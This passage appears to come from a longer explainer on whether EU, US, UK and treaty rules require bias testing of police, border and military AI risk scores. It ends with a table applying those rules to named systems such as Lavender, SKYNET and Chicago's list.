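Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Profiling includes the automated evaluation of someone's behavior, location or movements, so the ban could cover a police score trained only on phone records to pick out likely criminals. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. An informant's tip that Mara was carrying cash might count as such a fact, but her border trips shouldn't, because they are part of the behavior the score measures. Police could still argue that they never rely on the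 profile alone because an officer looks at every flag, and the ban's effect depends heavily on how courts treat that argument.

AI systems that the ban doesn't cover may still count as "high-risk". That category includes many systems that police use to assess a person's risk of offending or to profile people during investigations, as well as systems that border authorities use to assess travelers. Developers must test a high-risk system before use, against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and examine its data for bias. Public bodies must also identify which groups a system could harm before they use it. Those groups could include interpreters and journalists, so this is one of the few legal duties that might protect people who look suspicious only because of their jobs.

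The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems in these fields. Older systems are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

The duties also leave a lot to the developer. In the policing and border categories, outside assessors mainly check biometric systems, such as facial recognition, so a police force or its supplier could assess its own courier score. The Act sets no maximum false positive rate. Technical standards were supposed to fill in the details, but only one of those for high-risk systems was finished, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules leave the practical side of bias testing "completely undefined".

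The 2026 amendment now lets agencies that use high-risk systems, and the companies that develop them, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion to look for bias, if no other data would do and they delete it afterward. This removes one obstacle to testing. DUO, for example, had no such data on its students. However, the amendment does not require the agencies using a system to run these tests.

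The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, or to software that only carries out rules people wrote. It could apply if a model learned to add 10 points for a SIM change, but probably wouldn't if an analyst wrote that rule, even though Mara would get the same score.

British police are not bound by the EU rules, but they have an older duty to consider equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without properly checking it for racial or sex bias. The duty also applies to risk scores, but it covers only protected traits such as race and religion.

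### US rules and their waivers

A White House budget office memo from April 2025, M-25-21, gave US federal agencies until April 3, 2026 to test "high-impact" AI systems and put other safeguards in place, or stop using them. The National Law Review describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, privacy or safety. FairNow, a company that sells compliance software, says the memo presumes that law enforcement tools are high-impact.

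The Border Patrol's plate-reader algorithm therefore probably counts, and so would a similar model for financial records. The agency could argue that a tip is not the "principal basis" for a stop because a local officer makes the decision, but that argument would be weak when the officer pulls the driver over only because of the tip.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or get in the way of critical operations. According to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* (2025), the waiver needs a new certification each year. Small, short pilots may also be exempt if people can opt out "when possible". That wording may let an agency run a pilot on drivers who can't opt out because they don't know they are being scored.

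Agencies must disclose their waivers publicly, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. They can also avoid the requirements by reclassifying a system as not high-impact. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, some, including the State Department, had met it, others had reclassified systems, and a few appeared to have missed it.

The memo does not cover national security systems, and it binds only federal agencies. A city police department that revived Chicago's list would not have to follow it.

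### Legal review of weapons

Military targeting falls outside both sets of rules, but a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal to use. The United States and Israel never joined it, though the US military reviews weapons under its own policies. It is also disputed whether software that only suggests targets needs its own review, since it doesn't fire anything.

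If Lavender's ratings influenced whom the army bombed, as the officers told Abraham, a reviewer would have needed to know how many civilians it marked at the lowest threshold in use, which a review of the bomb alone could not show. But even a state bound by the treaty can choose its own method of review, and the treaty requires neither a statistical test nor publication of the results.

### Which systems the rules would reach

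If the systems described so far were in use today, the rules would probably apply as follows:

| System | Duty to test before use |
|---|---|
| Smart Check | Yes, under the AI Act from December 2027 |
| DUO's old score | Not under the AI Act, because people wrote its rules |
| Roermond's Sensing project | Under the AI Act only if the software learned or inferred more than its written profile |
| EU passenger screening | Not under the AI Act for hand-written criteria, though the EU court requires regular review; a trained model would be high-risk |
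| West Midlands and Avon and Somerset models | A British duty to check for bias, but only for protected traits |
| Border Patrol plate and financial scores | Yes, under the US memo, unless waived or reclassified |
| Quiet Skies and the Tren de Aragua scorecard | Probably not, because officials wrote the rules |
| Chicago's list | Not under the US memo, because the police are local |
| SKYNET | No, because of the national security exclusion |
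| Lavender | Disputed, and Israel has not joined the treaty |
| Canada's border scenarios and Xinjiang's platform | None of these rules applies |
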